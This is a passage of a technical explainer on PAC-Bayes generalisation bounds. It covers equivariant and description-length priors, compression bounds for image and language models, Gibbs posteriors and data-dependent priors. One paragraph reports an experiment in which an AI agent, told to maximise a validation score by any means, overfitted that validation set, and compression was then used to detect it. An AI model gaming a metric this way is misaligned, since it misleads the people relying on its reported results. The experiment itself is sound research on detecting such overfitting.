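| ModelNet | scaling | 137 (12.5%) | 0.525 (34.2%) | 0.424 (41.5%) |
| Top Tagging | Lorentz transformations | 3,321 (49.8%) | 0.591 (12.5%) | 0.419 (3.8%) |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Top Tagging contains simulated particle collisions. Lorentz transformations are the changes of viewpoint in special relativity. The paper's text gives the reduction in divergence on CIFAR-10 as more than 58%, but its table gives 37.7%. The table's row for the synthetic example also disagrees with the appendix, which describes that example as having a scaling symmetry.

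The equivariant model had a lower divergence, bound and error in every row. The guarantees are weak, however. The CIFAR-100 bound is vacuous, and the CIFAR-10 bound of 95.8% is worse than the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes. On rotated MNIST, the PAC-Bayes bound was 50.5%, whereas a standard bound from 10,000 held-out images would be about 23% for an observed error of 21.9%. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing models than for certifying their error.

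A large fall in divergence did not predict a large fall in error. On ModelNet, rotation in space cut the divergence by 89.2% but the error by only 2.0%, while scaling cut the divergence by 12.5% and the error by 41.5%. Beck and Ochs attribute the tighter bounds mainly to the divergence. That explanation fits the MNIST rotation result, but for synthetic data and ModelNet scaling, where the bound improved most, nearly all of the improvement came from lower error.

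The comparison also mixes the effects of symmetry and pretraining. Beck and Ochs centred each prior on weights from a short training run on a separate part of the data, which makes the prior data-dependent. The divergence therefore measures how far each network moved after that run. The theorem, however, concerns a single prior and posterior before and after averaging. Only the synthetic example, where Beck and Ochs removed the non-symmetric terms from a formula, tests averaging directly.

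### When the labels lack the symmetry

Averaging never increases the divergence, whatever the labels are, but it does not necessarily lower the risk. Beck and Ochs note that training error and true risk may both increase when a model has to respect a symmetry that the data lack.

A symmetry can conflict with the correct labels, as when turning a 6 upside down produces a 9. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a lower bound on the error in such cases. An invariant classifier gives every member of an orbit the same label, so at best it misclassifies those whose correct label is not the most common one in the orbit. If 6 and 9 each make up a tenth of the digits and are equally common in every orbit that contains either, the classifier must get at least 10% of all digits wrong.

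Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. It recognised 63.1% of the 6s and 76.2% of the 9s, compared with 94.9% and 96.1% for an ordinary convolutional network. The invariant network's overall error was 7.5%, slightly below the theoretical lower bound, probably because a rotated 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the same network had more trouble with 2 and 5, which look similar when one is reflected. Its accuracy on 2s was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network.

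More data does not remove this kind of error. In the counting example at the start, symmetry lowered the complexity term by 0.092 at 10,000 examples, so an unavoidable error of 0.10 would cancel the whole gain. At 100,000 examples the gain is only 0.029, but the unavoidable error would still be 0.10. If both digits are common in the training data, the error will be visible in the empirical risk.

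Enforcing a symmetry can also reduce accuracy when the labels share it. Lawrence and colleagues analyse linear regression in which a feature that changes under the group is strongly correlated with one that doesn't. The changing feature helps prediction, but an invariant method can't use it. This result is consistent with Beck and Ochs, because they compare a given model with its own average, while Lawrence and colleagues compare models fitted to a finite sample.

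Many datasets have preferred orientations. To measure them, Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly rotated ones. An accuracy of 50% means the data have no preferred orientation. The test revealed strong preferences in ModelNet40 and in several standard collections of molecules and materials. If examples appear in other orientations at deployment, a feature that relied on the preferred one becomes spurious. An invariant model ignores orientation, so it may lose accuracy on the training distribution but regain it under shift.

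### Shifts within orbits

Beck and Ochs's theorem also has a consequence for distribution shift. The argument below is a derivation from the theorem, not an experimental result.

Take an equivariant model f and write an input as g·x₀, where x₀ is its representative and g is the transformation that produces the input. Let ℓ be the loss and ξ the noise in the label. Then

ℓ( f(g·x₀), f\*(g·x₀, ξ) ) = ℓ( g·f(x₀), g·f\*(x₀, ξ) ) = ℓ( f(x₀), f\*(x₀, ξ) ).

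The left-hand equality uses the equivariance of the model and the labels, and the right-hand equality uses the invariance of the loss. The transformation g no longer appears, so the model's risk depends only on the distribution of representatives and noise. Beck and Ochs prove this for one data distribution. If two data distributions have the same distribution of representatives and noise, applying the result to each shows that the model has the same risk under both.

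Suppose, then, that deployment changes only how often each version of an input appears. The model's risk is the same as in training. Averaging over a posterior on equivariant models gives

R_deployment(Q) = R_training(Q) ≤ r(Q) + complexity term,

with the inequality holding with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample. The bound needs no extra term for the shift. The derivation assumes the following:

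- The same equivariant rule f\* produces the labels in training and deployment. The noise is independent of the input and has the same distribution in both.
- Every model to which the posterior gives weight is exactly equivariant under the group.
- Transforming the prediction and the label together leaves the loss unchanged. In classification this is automatic if the transformations preserve labels.
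- The group acts measurably, a technical condition, and only the identity leaves any input unchanged, so each input has a unique representative and transformation.
- The distribution of representatives is the same in training and deployment.
- The usual PAC-Bayes conditions hold: independent training examples from one distribution, a loss between 0 and 1, and a prior fixed independently of the sample.

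The loss need not be convex, so the result covers ordinary classification error. The loss must be invariant, however. The lemma in Beck and Ochs's appendix does not list this condition, but its proof uses it.

In the example of the picture that is upright 97% of the time, suppose all four orientations become equally common in deployment. The original model's squared error rises from 0.03 to 0.75. The averaged model outputs 0.97 for every orientation, so its error stays at 0.0009.

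The guarantee does not apply if the mix of orbits changes. A rotation-invariant classifier is not protected when water birds start to appear over land, because rotating an image of a lake does not turn it into an image of a forest. The guarantee also does not apply exactly to a network that is only approximately equivariant. Beck and Ochs's MNIST network is exactly equivariant only for rotations by multiples of 45°, so the guarantee does not cover a shift from upright digits to digits tilted by 20°.

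*LieAugmenter* (2025) treats a related case, in which one fixed transformation acts on every input and label. It proves that the risk of an exactly equivariant model is unchanged. For an approximately equivariant model, the risk can change by at most L times the average discrepancy between the prediction for the transformed input and the transformed prediction for the original input, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the prediction.

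### Learned invariance and tests under shift

Engineers often use data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data, instead of building the symmetry into the architecture. This doesn't lower the KL divergence, because the prior and posterior still cover non-symmetric models. It also doesn't guarantee that the trained network is invariant on new inputs.

As Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rotated MNIST digits, the networks' outputs varied less across rotations of digits but more across rotations of pictures of clothing. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) contrasts this learned invariance with built-in invariance, which holds on any data distribution because it is a property of the function. Augmentation is also redundant for an exactly equivariant network, since a transformed copy of a training example produces the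 same loss as the original.

Experiments on shift agree with the derivation where its conditions hold. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* reports on networks trained to predict motion from scenes within a 90° wedge, then tested on the same held-out scenes rotated into each quadrant. The equivariant network's relative error in predicting the agent's own position was about 0.001 in all four quadrants. An ordinary network 5.6 times larger had an error of 0.0018 in the quadrant it had seen and up to 0.089 in the others, about fifty times higher. Even that was well below 1, the error from predicting that nothing moves.

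In robot control, equivariance protected only partly against rotation. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested policies that act on camera images and instructions, after rotating the objects and the robot's gripper. The ordinary policy's success rate fell from 83.4% with no rotation to 25.0% at 10°, and to almost zero at 25° in either direction. The equivariant policies also degraded, but more slowly. The cameras stayed where they were, so the new images were not simply rotated copies of the training images. The shift therefore did not stay within orbits of image rotation, which may explain part of the loss.

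These methods require someone to choose the right symmetry group. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, identify this as a limitation of equivariant networks and study networks that learn the transformations from examples. They demonstrate the approach on simple rotated and shifted digits and describe scaling to more complex data as an open challenge. Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *RECON*, add that real symmetries often cover only part of a group or differ between objects. For example, a handwritten 7 may tilt by up to 30° in either direction but never appear upside down.

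The training data may not show whether the chosen group is right. Wang and colleagues call a symmetry extrinsic when its transformations take every training input to one that never occurs in the data. Imposing such a symmetry can hurt performance even without distribution shift. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so an exact mirror image of a scene never occurred. A policy that treated mirror images as equivalent could tell left from right only by the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

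Under distribution shift, an extrinsic symmetry determines the model's output on inputs that the training data carry no information about. Beck and Ochs require the labels to follow the symmetry only on inputs that can occur. If every training picture is upright, this condition holds for rotations regardless of the correct labels for rotated pictures, so a low training error is no evidence that the symmetry will hold in deployment. A network trained only on upright 6s can be invariant to rotation and make no training errors, but it will label every upright 9 as a 6.

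## Priors that favour short descriptions

A description-length prior requires only a code, a fixed way of writing each model as a string of zeros and ones. The engineer doesn't have to name a symmetry, as they would to build one into a prior. The prior over formulas described earlier is a description-length prior, and the same method works for neural networks.

### From a code to a prior

Suppose no model's string is the beginning of another's, so a decoder reading a stream of bits can tell where each model ends. If one model has the string 010, no other string can start with 010, which rules out an eighth of all longer strings. A model with an L-bit string likewise rules out a share 2^−L of longer strings, and the shares of all the models add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, so the engineer can treat the shares as prior probabilities. If the posterior puts all its weight on one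 model, the KL divergence is ln(1/2^−L) = L × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit of description.

A compressed file usually does not mark its own end, which creates a small extra cost. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so the shares for a single length can already add up to 1, and the sum over all lengths has no limit. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, solve this by giving each length L a weight m(L), with the weights adding up to 1, and dividing that weight among the strings of that length. Then

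KL ≤ L ln 2 + ln(1/m(L)).

One suggestion is to give equal weight to every description length up to 2⁷² bits, which adds 50 nats to the complexity term for any model. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses weights that fall as 1/L², where L is the length in bits. This adds about 2 ln L, or 18 nats for a model of 8,000 bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the method to compressed adapters for safety judges, and reduces the 18 nats to 13 with a more efficient code for the length.

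The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, uses the shortest possible descriptions. The description length of a model h is then its Kolmogorov complexity K(h), the length of the shortest program that outputs h and marks its own end. No algorithm can compute K(h) in general. But any file that decodes to h, together with a record of the file's length, is a program that outputs h and marks its own end. The combined size of the file and the record is therefore an upper limit on K(h), and the engineer can use it in the bound.

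With n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model coded in 8,000 bits has a KL divergence of at most 5,563 nats and a complexity term of about 0.24. For a model coded in 800 bits, the corresponding figures are 568 nats and 0.076, and the term would be 0.075 without the nats needed to encode the length. Compressing from 8,000 bits to 800 therefore improves the bound if it adds less than 16 percentage points to the training error.

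Short codes help even more when a model makes no training errors. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves that, for any code that satisfies Kraft's inequality, the risk is then at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where L is the length of the model's code in bits and n is the number of training examples. With about 50,000 examples, the bound is 11% for a code of 8,000 bits and 1.1% for one of 800.

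### Computing a bound step by step

The engineer fixes the code before she looks at the sample. The code includes the network's architecture, the software that turns bits back into weights and the seed for any random numbers. She can choose some settings after seeing the data, but she then has to record her choice in the string. Recording one of ten options takes at most four bits.

She then trains the network in a restricted space. Lotfi and colleagues write its D weights as

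θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d trainable numbers, with d much smaller than D. The seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the string needs to contain only w.

Sparsity and low rank can both shorten the string that describes a network. Pruning makes a network sparse by setting most of its weights to zero, so the string lists only the positions and values of the rest. A common method for low rank is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. The string then contains only the thin matrices.

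The next step is quantisation, which rounds each number to one of k levels. Lotfi and colleagues learn the levels during training, so the network can adjust to the rounding.

She encodes the result with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones. The d numbers take about d × H bits, where H is the entropy of the level frequencies and is at most log₂ k. Each level takes another 16 bits for its value and log₂ d bits, rounded up, for its frequency. The total is 791 bits for 450 trainable numbers with three equally common levels, and 8,114 bits for 4,000 numbers with four equally common levels. These totals are close to the two sizes in the example above.

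Finally, she measures the training error of the quantised model and puts it into the bound with the code length. She can't use the error from before quantisation, because the string describes the quantised model.

Each restriction can raise the training error by an amount that depends on the data. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The network could fit any labels perfectly, and pruning half of its weights barely lowered its training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster when more of the labels were random, so a network that has memorised its examples needs more of its weights than one that has found a pattern.

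The overheads also matter once the code is very short. In an adapter that Lamb and colleagues describe for a 32-layer model, the weights take 64 bits, but the scales needed to undo the rounding take 512. Sharing one scale across all layers cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

### Results for image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues obtained the first informative bound for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, on the MNIST digits. They kept only 1.5% of its weights and rounded them to 16 levels, which compressed the network to an 8.1 KiB file. The rounded values take up about 3.2 KiB, so most of the file records which weights they kept.

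They then added random noise to the surviving weights, which barely affected accuracy. The noise spread the posterior over many similar networks, which lowered the divergence and reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB.

| Source | Data | Effective size | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 6.23 KiB | 46% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 350 KiB | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% |
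| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 94.1% |

The results table in Lotfi and colleagues' paper gives 93.5% for ImageNet, but the text gives 94.1%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so both ImageNet bounds are barely informative. Zhou and colleagues' network got 35% of its training images wrong. They used a version of Catoni's bound, which is much tighter than the square-root form when the divergence is large relative to the sample size. The square-root form would have given a limit above 120%.

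Lotfi and colleagues' files are far smaller, but their networks probably fit the data less well. Under the kl form of the bound, a 0.38 KB file and an error bound of 11.6% imply a training error of about 4% on MNIST. The same calculation gives about 74% on ImageNet. If these estimates are right, the two ImageNet bounds are close because Lotfi and colleagues' network has a short code but fits badly, while the other fits fairly well but needs a long code.

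### Results for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, treating each training document as one example. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). The early bounds therefore required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which severely degraded their performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counted each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example, and extended the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

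Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bounds and applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. If quantisation leaves three bits per parameter, describing the model takes about 0.1 nats per training token. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher, with quantisation accounting for 0.1 of the difference. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats. The bound covers the expected loss when one redraws each token but keeps the training text before it, so it does not apply to entirely new documents.

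Quantised weights take up more space as the model grows, however little it has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding a training process instead of the weights. A student model generates numbered batches of text from its own predictions. A teacher model, which is training on real text, selects one of these batches, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting point, the random seed and the numbers of the selected batches can repeat the training exactly, so those numbers are a complete code for the student. The code length for each selection is roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, which is small when their predictions are similar.

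For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter. For models with up to a billion parameters, the resulting bounds are tighter than those from an idealised four-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. In one experiment with two billion characters of training text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Lotfi and colleagues' method had given better bounds for smaller models, even though larger ones usually generalise better.

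Writing out such a code would take an impractical amount of computation, but the bound requires only that the code exists and that its length is known. Measuring the length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The length grows when a model trains repeatedly on the same text. In a test with 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass through the data, and further passes raised the complexity term more than they lowered the training loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a guarantee from a related sequential code.

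Fine-tuning allows much shorter codes, because the code has to describe only the change to a pretrained model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on tasks where software can check the answers. They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter, then trained a student to imitate it using only 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices. They rounded each of these 3,984 numbers to one of five levels.

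The last column of the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the student's measured accuracy and the guaranteed accuracy. It is calculated with the paper's formula from its code lengths and sample sizes.

| Task | Code length (bits) | Training problems | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,726 | 456,285 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 3,426 | 504,885 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 | 438,908 | 8.3 |
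| Database queries | 7,987 | 2,544,390 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the original model. But compression through imitation and rounding lost 6 to 11 points of the teacher's accuracy on every task except database queries. An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 1 on the same model gave a vacuous bound at every level of rounding. Like other standard PAC-Bayes bounds, these guarantees do not cover distribution shift.

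### Shortness depends on the language

The code for the mathematics model takes less than a kilobyte, but it works only with a decoder that contains the pretrained model. At 16 bits per weight, that model takes about 8 gigabytes, none of which counts towards the code length. Most of the mathematical knowledge is in the decoder, and the bound covers only the small change that fine-tuning made.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, for any model, some code gives it a short description. For example, an engineer can reserve the string 0 for one chosen network and put a 1 in front of every other model's string. The chosen network then takes one bit to describe, and every other model takes one bit more than before.

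The choice of language can matter unless the sample is very large. The shortest programs for the same output in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Theorists sometimes cite this to argue that the choice matters little, but a 10,000-bit translator is enough on its own to produce a complexity term of 0.26 with 50,000 examples.

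Lotfi and colleagues' experiments illustrate how a code can include knowledge about the data. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, each with 500,000 parameters. The convolutional network was easier to compress and had the better bound. After they shuffled the pixels, it became much harder to compress, and its bound was worse than that of the fully connected network, which the shuffling did not hurt. Shuffling every image in the same way preserves all the information but separates neighbouring pixels, and a convolutional network can describe patterns briefly only when they involve neighbouring pixels.

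Pretraining can also supply such knowledge. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random starting point θ₀ with weights trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. They point out that the bound does not explain why the pretrained weights are good.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives an extreme case. An AI agent searched for good ways to train a model, using a validation set to compare its attempts. A second agent received the training data and a short prompt describing the best strategy, but no validation data. For one language model with about 30 non-default design choices, a 16-token prompt was enough to match the original performance, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens. A prompt this short works because the second agent has prior knowledge of how people usually train such models.

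Even a 32-token prompt can have a large complexity term under an uninformative prior. With a uniform prior over prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues' formula gives a term of about 0.20. A prior that favours plausible prompts would reduce it, but they leave open how to construct one. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also reports that uninformative priors over prompts can give vacuous bounds on small samples, and that informative priors can tighten them.

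A code for weights also assigns different strings to models that behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all such models. Suppose three models have a prior probability of 1/3 each, and two of them have the same loss on every input. Specifying one of the two takes ln 3 nats. Their shared behaviour has probability 2/3, so specifying it takes ln 1.5 nats, which saves ln 2 nats, or one bit. In a test on very small networks with binary weights, adding the probabilities reduced the description length from 10 bits to 8.4.

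Because the language can be chosen freely, it is important that the decoder does not depend on the sample. Lamb and colleagues state that this condition also applies to the pretrained model, which may be hard to ensure when the sample is public. Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, so Qwen3.5, which appeared in 2026, may have been pretrained on some of them. If it was, the standard proof does not apply to those problems.

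The language also determines which of two rules is simpler. If "water in the background" has a shorter description in that language than the shape of a bird, the prior favours the spurious feature.

### The compressed model and the original

A compression bound applies to the model that the string describes. In Qiu and colleagues' method that model is the student, not the teacher, and in Bertran and colleagues' method it is the second agent's model. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether such a bound can extend to the uncompressed network.

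The engineer can extend it by measuring how often the two models disagree. If they give different answers on a fraction ε of inputs, their error rates differ by at most ε, so adding ε to the compressed model's bound gives a bound for the original. She can estimate ε without labels, but she needs fresh inputs because she used the training inputs to produce both models. Eamaz and Soltanalian use fresh inputs in a similar way. By their formula, if the models agree on all of 1,000 fresh inputs, the disagreement rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

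This works well for light quantisation but not for heavy compression. If the original is ten points more accurate than the compressed model, the two disagree on at least a tenth of inputs, so the original's bound is at least ten points looser than the compressed model's, even though the original is more accurate. If the fresh inputs have labels, the engineer can measure the original's error on them directly.

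Without this kind of check, the original model may have overfitted even if the compressed model has a good bound. Bertran and colleagues gave their first agent access to the validation data and told it to maximise its score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data. This advantage disappeared when the second agent worked from a short prompt. Checking whether each result survived compression identified all the overfitted checkpoints and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A matching score is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the original has not overfitted.

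Zhou and colleagues prove a partial converse. If a training method overfits on average, its output must contain substantial information about the training set, so no lossless code can describe that output briefly on average. The result does not apply to lossy compression, because pruning and rounding may remove the details the network memorised.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) seeks bounds for trained networks as they are, without compressing them. An engineer can instead deploy the compressed model, as Lamb and colleagues intend for their judges. The bound then applies to the model in use, but its users have to accept any accuracy lost in compression.

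## How much a better prior can tighten the bound

A symmetry or a short code tightens a PAC-Bayes bound by lowering the KL divergence between posterior and prior. The possible improvement depends on the tightest bound that a given prior allows over all posteriors. Catoni's bound is convenient for working this out because its best posterior has a simple formula.

### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs posterior

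Olivier Catoni's bound of 2004 has the same conditions as the standard theorem and one extra number, λ, which the engineer fixes before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ KL(Q‖P) + λ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

The temperature λ sets how much each nat of divergence adds to the bound. At λ = 0.01, each nat adds one percentage point. A lower λ reduces this amount but raises the last term. With the ideal λ, the terms after r(Q) add up to √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)], slightly less than the complexity term in the square-root form. But the ideal λ depends on the divergence, which the engineer doesn't know in advance. She can prepare bounds for several values of λ, as long as she divides δ among them.

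The posterior that minimises the right-hand side is the Gibbs posterior,

Q(h) ∝ P(h) exp(−r(h)/λ).

The Gibbs posterior multiplies each model's prior weight by exp(−r(h)/λ), where r(h) is the model's empirical risk, and then normalises the weights. At λ = 0.01, each extra percentage point of training error divides a model's weight by about 2.7. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the log-likelihood in place of −r(h)/λ.

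In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) give an example with two models and 500 training examples. One model makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a weight of 1/2. With λ = 0.01, the Gibbs posterior multiplies the bad model's weight by e⁻⁵⁰, which leaves practically all the weight on the good one. The divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and at δ = 0.05 the bound is

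0 + 0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.062.

The posterior's guarantee is far better than the prior's average training error of 25%. A prior that puts all its weight on a single model with 10% training error has a much lower average, but the posterior must then equal the prior, and the bound is 0.155. For a tight bound, a prior needs some weight on very good models, and it matters little how bad the others are. The bound depends on the amount of that weight only through its logarithm. If the perfect model in the first prior had a weight of 1/1,000 instead of 1/2, the bound would be 0.124.

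Catoni published a tighter bound in 2007. For any β > 0 fixed in advance,

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^−β).

A Gibbs posterior minimises this bound too, with temperature 1/(nβ). In the two-model example, β = 5 gives a limit of 0.74% instead of 6.2%.

Better formulas can't tighten the bound much further. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) study a general theorem that includes most of the well-known PAC-Bayes bounds as special cases. They prove that, for a fixed dataset, prior and posterior, no bound from this theorem is tighter than Catoni's 2007 bound with the best β. That bound equals the kl form without the term ln(2√n), which is 6.2 nats at n = 60,000. The engineer generally can't reach even this limit, because she has to choose β before seeing the data. When the divergence is hundreds or thousands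 of nats, saving 6.2 makes little difference, so a substantially better bound has to come from a better prior.

### Only the distribution of training risk counts

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for certain PAC-Bayesian bounds, the best guarantee over all posteriors depends only on how the prior distributes empirical risk, meaning how much of its mass lies on models with each level of training error. Their main theorem covers bounds that depend on the data only through the posterior's average empirical risk and otherwise depend only on a divergence such as KL. These include the square-root form, the kl form and Catoni's bounds.

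In the spam example, spreading the posterior over ten equally good rules lowered the divergence. More generally, if several models have equal training error, redistributing their posterior probability in proportion to the prior leaves the average training error unchanged and never raises the divergence. The best posterior therefore weights them this way, and they affect the bound only through their combined prior mass, whether they are symmetric, have short descriptions or have neither property.

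The paper also proves that moving prior mass from models with higher training error to models with lower training error can never worsen the best guarantee. Structure can tighten the bound only by moving mass in this way. In the earlier counting example with 1,000 inputs in sets of four, requiring invariance raised the prior mass on the correct labelling from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁵⁰. If the correct labelling had not been invariant, the same requirement would have lowered its mass to zero.

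The theorem also applies across datasets. No model can have a true error below 50% on a randomly labelled copy of a two-class task, so a valid bound for the copy must nearly always be at least 50%. If models drawn from the prior have the same distribution of training error on both datasets, the best bound for the real task is no better. A useful prior must therefore make real labels easier to fit than random ones, which is a substantive assumption about the task.

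Generic priors on neural networks can fail this requirement. Picard-Weibel and colleagues cite results showing that, as fully connected networks with suitably scaled Gaussian weights become very wide and deep, a network drawn from the prior gives nearly the same output for every input, so almost no mass lies on accurate models. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of model classes. Theory can guarantee that a learner doesn't overfit, or that it doesn't underfit, but apparently not both without an assumption that suits the problem.

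The theorem does not cover some bounds, such as Bernstein-type bounds. These also use the variance of the losses, so two priors with the same distribution of average training error may give different guarantees.

### The mass that a good guarantee requires

How much mass on good models is enough? Suppose a fraction q of the prior's mass lies on models with no training errors, and all the other models are useless. A posterior that keeps only the good models, in their prior proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/q). With the ideal λ, Catoni's 2004 bound is then √[(ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]. For this to be at most G, the fraction has to satisfy

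q ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a guarantee of 1.5% error from 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, which researchers have achieved on the MNIST digits. For this guarantee, the formula gives q ≥ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Their theorem also allows for good models that make some training errors, and they calculate that the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on models with under 1.65% training error.

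This looks like a tiny amount, but a prior chosen without data may have far less. In a description-length prior, a single model would need a code of at most 37 bits to supply that much mass by itself. The paper gives several other comparisons for a ten-class task like MNIST:

- A model that guesses every label independently has a chance of less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting under 1.65% of them wrong.
- Suppose the prior already sorts the images perfectly into ten groups and only has to guess which digit each group represents. There are 10! ways to match groups with digits, so the correct matching has a mass of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough.
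- Suppose instead that the prior sorts the images into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and labels each cluster at random. One wrong label produces 5% error, so all 20 must be right. The mass is about 10⁻²⁰, far too little.

With ten clusters per digit, the prior mass on models with less than 1.5% error falls below 10⁻⁹⁵. A real data-free prior contains much less information about handwriting than any of these cluster priors.

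The threshold depends heavily on the choice of bound, and the figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² applies to one simple bound, not to PAC-Bayes in general. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less prior mass, and the difference is very large for models with no training errors. When the posterior picks the perfect labelling, the prior with 20 clusters has a divergence of 46 nats. The kl form then gives a guarantee of about 0.1%, much better than the target that this prior fails to reach with the 2004 bound. Even the prior with ten clusters per digit would give about 0.4%. For models with 1% training error, the kl form requires a mass of about 10⁻²¹ to certify 1.5%.

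The theorem about the distribution of risk holds for the kl form, but good data-free priors are hard to find in practice. The best of them, compression priors, gave a certified error of 11.6% on MNIST. Researchers who certified errors near 1.5% used some of the labelled data to build the prior.

### Priors fitted on part of the data

To build a data-dependent prior, the engineer splits the n training examples into two parts. She trains a network on the first part, of size m, and centres a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights. She may then train the posterior on all n examples. The prior is independent of only the second part, so she must compute the empirical risk and the complexity term from those n − m examples.

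The KL divergence falls because a network trained on part of the data usually ends up near the one trained on all of it, so the centres of the prior and the posterior are close together. However, fewer examples remain for the bound. If 70% of the data go into the prior, the divergence is divided by 0.3n instead of n, so each nat counts 3.3 times as much. The split helps if the fall in divergence outweighs this effect.

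Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* that a data-dependent prior can give a tighter bound than any data-free prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. For a bound that is linear in the divergence, such as Catoni's 2004 bound, the best data-free prior on average is the posterior averaged over all possible training samples. They call it the oracle prior because computing it requires knowing the distribution.

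Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, whose inputs have a few informative dimensions and many dimensions of pure noise. The learning algorithm adds each example to the weights in turn, with a step size of 1/t for example t. Early examples therefore leave the most noise in the weights, and the first 24 contribute 98% of its variance. No prior fixed in advance can predict this noise, and even the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound. A prior that may depend on the first 24 examples can account for most of the noise, which lowers the bound to about 15%.

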